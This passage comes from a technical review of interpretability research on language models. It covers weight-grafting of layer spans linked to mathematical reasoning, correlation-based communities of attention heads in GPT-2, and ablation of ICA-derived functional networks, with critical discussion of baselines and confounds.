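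The researchers also tried simpler ways to choose the layers. Spans around the largest weight change scored 7.1 points lower on average than the selected spans, but in four of the six models they were at the very start of the network, where a graft may do damage for other reasons. The middle layers are a fairer comparison. They were the selected span in Ministral 14B, and in the other five models the selected span beat them in 13 of 15 tests, by 6.8 points on average. Spans around the largest change in the CKA matrix itself scored 4.9 points lower than the selected spans, so the diffusion map seems to add something to the raw similarities.

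The results depended heavily on the text used to find the span. When the researchers chose spans with AIME problems, the grafts beat the average of three random spans in three of six models on AIME 2024 and one of six on AIME 2025, compared with five of six for MATH-87. The researchers suspect that the analysis works better on problems the models can solve, although the sets also differ in size and content.

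The researchers chose other spans with Wikipedia passages and with random words. The table shows the average gains for five models. It leaves out Llama because they tested these spans only once in that model.

| Text used to choose the span | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-87 problems | +2.5 | +5.4 | +6.0 |
| Wikipedia passages | +0.4 | +2.4 | +3.9 |
| Random words | −2.1 | −3.6 | −0.7 |

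Wikipedia worked surprisingly well for a text with no mathematics problems. In Qwen 7B, the Wikipedia span contained the whole MATH-87 span. In Ministral 14B, however, the two spans didn't overlap, and the Wikipedia graft did better on AIME 2024.

The span also depends on settings that have little to do with reasoning. When the researchers measured movement from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model, they got completely different spans in all three Ministral models. They used a stricter threshold for Llama because the usual one selected 15 of its 32 layers. In OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, they tracked layers 8–14. Grafting these layers from the end of supervised training into the base model raised its score on MATH-87 from 34.7 to 41.7 correct answers, but grafting layers 22–28 raised it to 44.7. The label "reasoning-related region" therefore seems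 too definite, since the method finds one good place to graft from and there may be others.

A successful graft also doesn't show that the donor depends on those layers. The researchers tested this with UltraMedical, a Llama model trained on medicine. Copying its layers 13–18 into the general model it came from raised accuracy on medical exam questions by 6.4 points (3.7 to 9.2). The reverse exchange, which put the general model's layers into UltraMedical, changed accuracy by +0.9 points (−1.3 to 3.0). It should have lowered accuracy if UltraMedical relied on those layers for its medical ability. The same exchange in the reasoning models would show whether their reasoning depends on the spans.

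The graft also does not test the geometry directly, because it replaces every weight in six to nine layers, and most of those weights may be unrelated to the shift in the gradient. The researchers used the gradient to choose which layers to examine, and the graft showed that the weights there were useful.

### Networks that are active together

Neuroscientists can also find brain networks without choosing a task, as Shain and Fedorenko did for language. For a transformer, the closest equivalent is to run the model on a large, varied collection of text and see which parts are active together.

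In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at each of 100,000 tokens, then correlated these values for every pair of heads. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, which makes their output sizes rise and fall together, so the main version of the analysis first removes the effect of the stream's overall size. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the heads into communities.

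The researchers did not intervene on the model themselves. As a causal check, they compared the communities with a circuit that earlier work had found by activation patching. The circuit has 26 heads in seven roles and completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Agreement between the communities and the roles, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.37 in the main version and 0.41 without the correction. The same analysis of a network with random weights gave 0.05. Shuffling the roles among the 26 heads gave about 0.17, which is the fairer baseline.

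Correlated activity therefore contains some information about causal roles. Part of the agreement could come from depth, because heads with the same role tend to be in nearby layers, and nearby heads may be correlated for other reasons. Li and colleagues present the communities as a source of hypotheses for causal tests, which seems the right use.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, went further and silenced the networks they found. They used independent component analysis, which treats each recorded signal as a mixture of a few hidden signals that are as independent of each other as possible:

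X = AS

X contains the outputs of the feed-forward layers over a text, S contains the hidden signals, and A records how strongly each unit takes part in each signal. The units with the largest values in a component form a network.

Silencing ten such networks in GPT-2, which together make up less than 2% of the 9,216 units, cut accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 91.6% to 54.4%. Guessing would give about 50%. Silencing a random 15% of units left accuracy at 90.8%. When the networks were silenced one at a time on a test of sorting news articles by topic, four of them, including one with only 21 units, caused most of the drop in accuracy.

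Outlier units could explain much of this. Unlike a localizer's t-statistic, the values in A depend on the scale of the activations, so outliers are more likely to pass the threshold. In Qwen2.5-3B, silencing the networks reduced accuracy to zero on five of six classification tests. Guessing would score much higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

Liu and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping only the units in the networks and silencing the rest of the feed-forward outputs. With ten networks, or 86 units, GPT-2 sorted 68.5% of the news articles correctly. With 512 networks, or 1,606 units, it matched the intact model's 86.1%. Those 1,606 units are enough for the task when attention is left intact. Keeping the 1,606 units with the largest activations instead would show whether the component analysis found more than the outliers.
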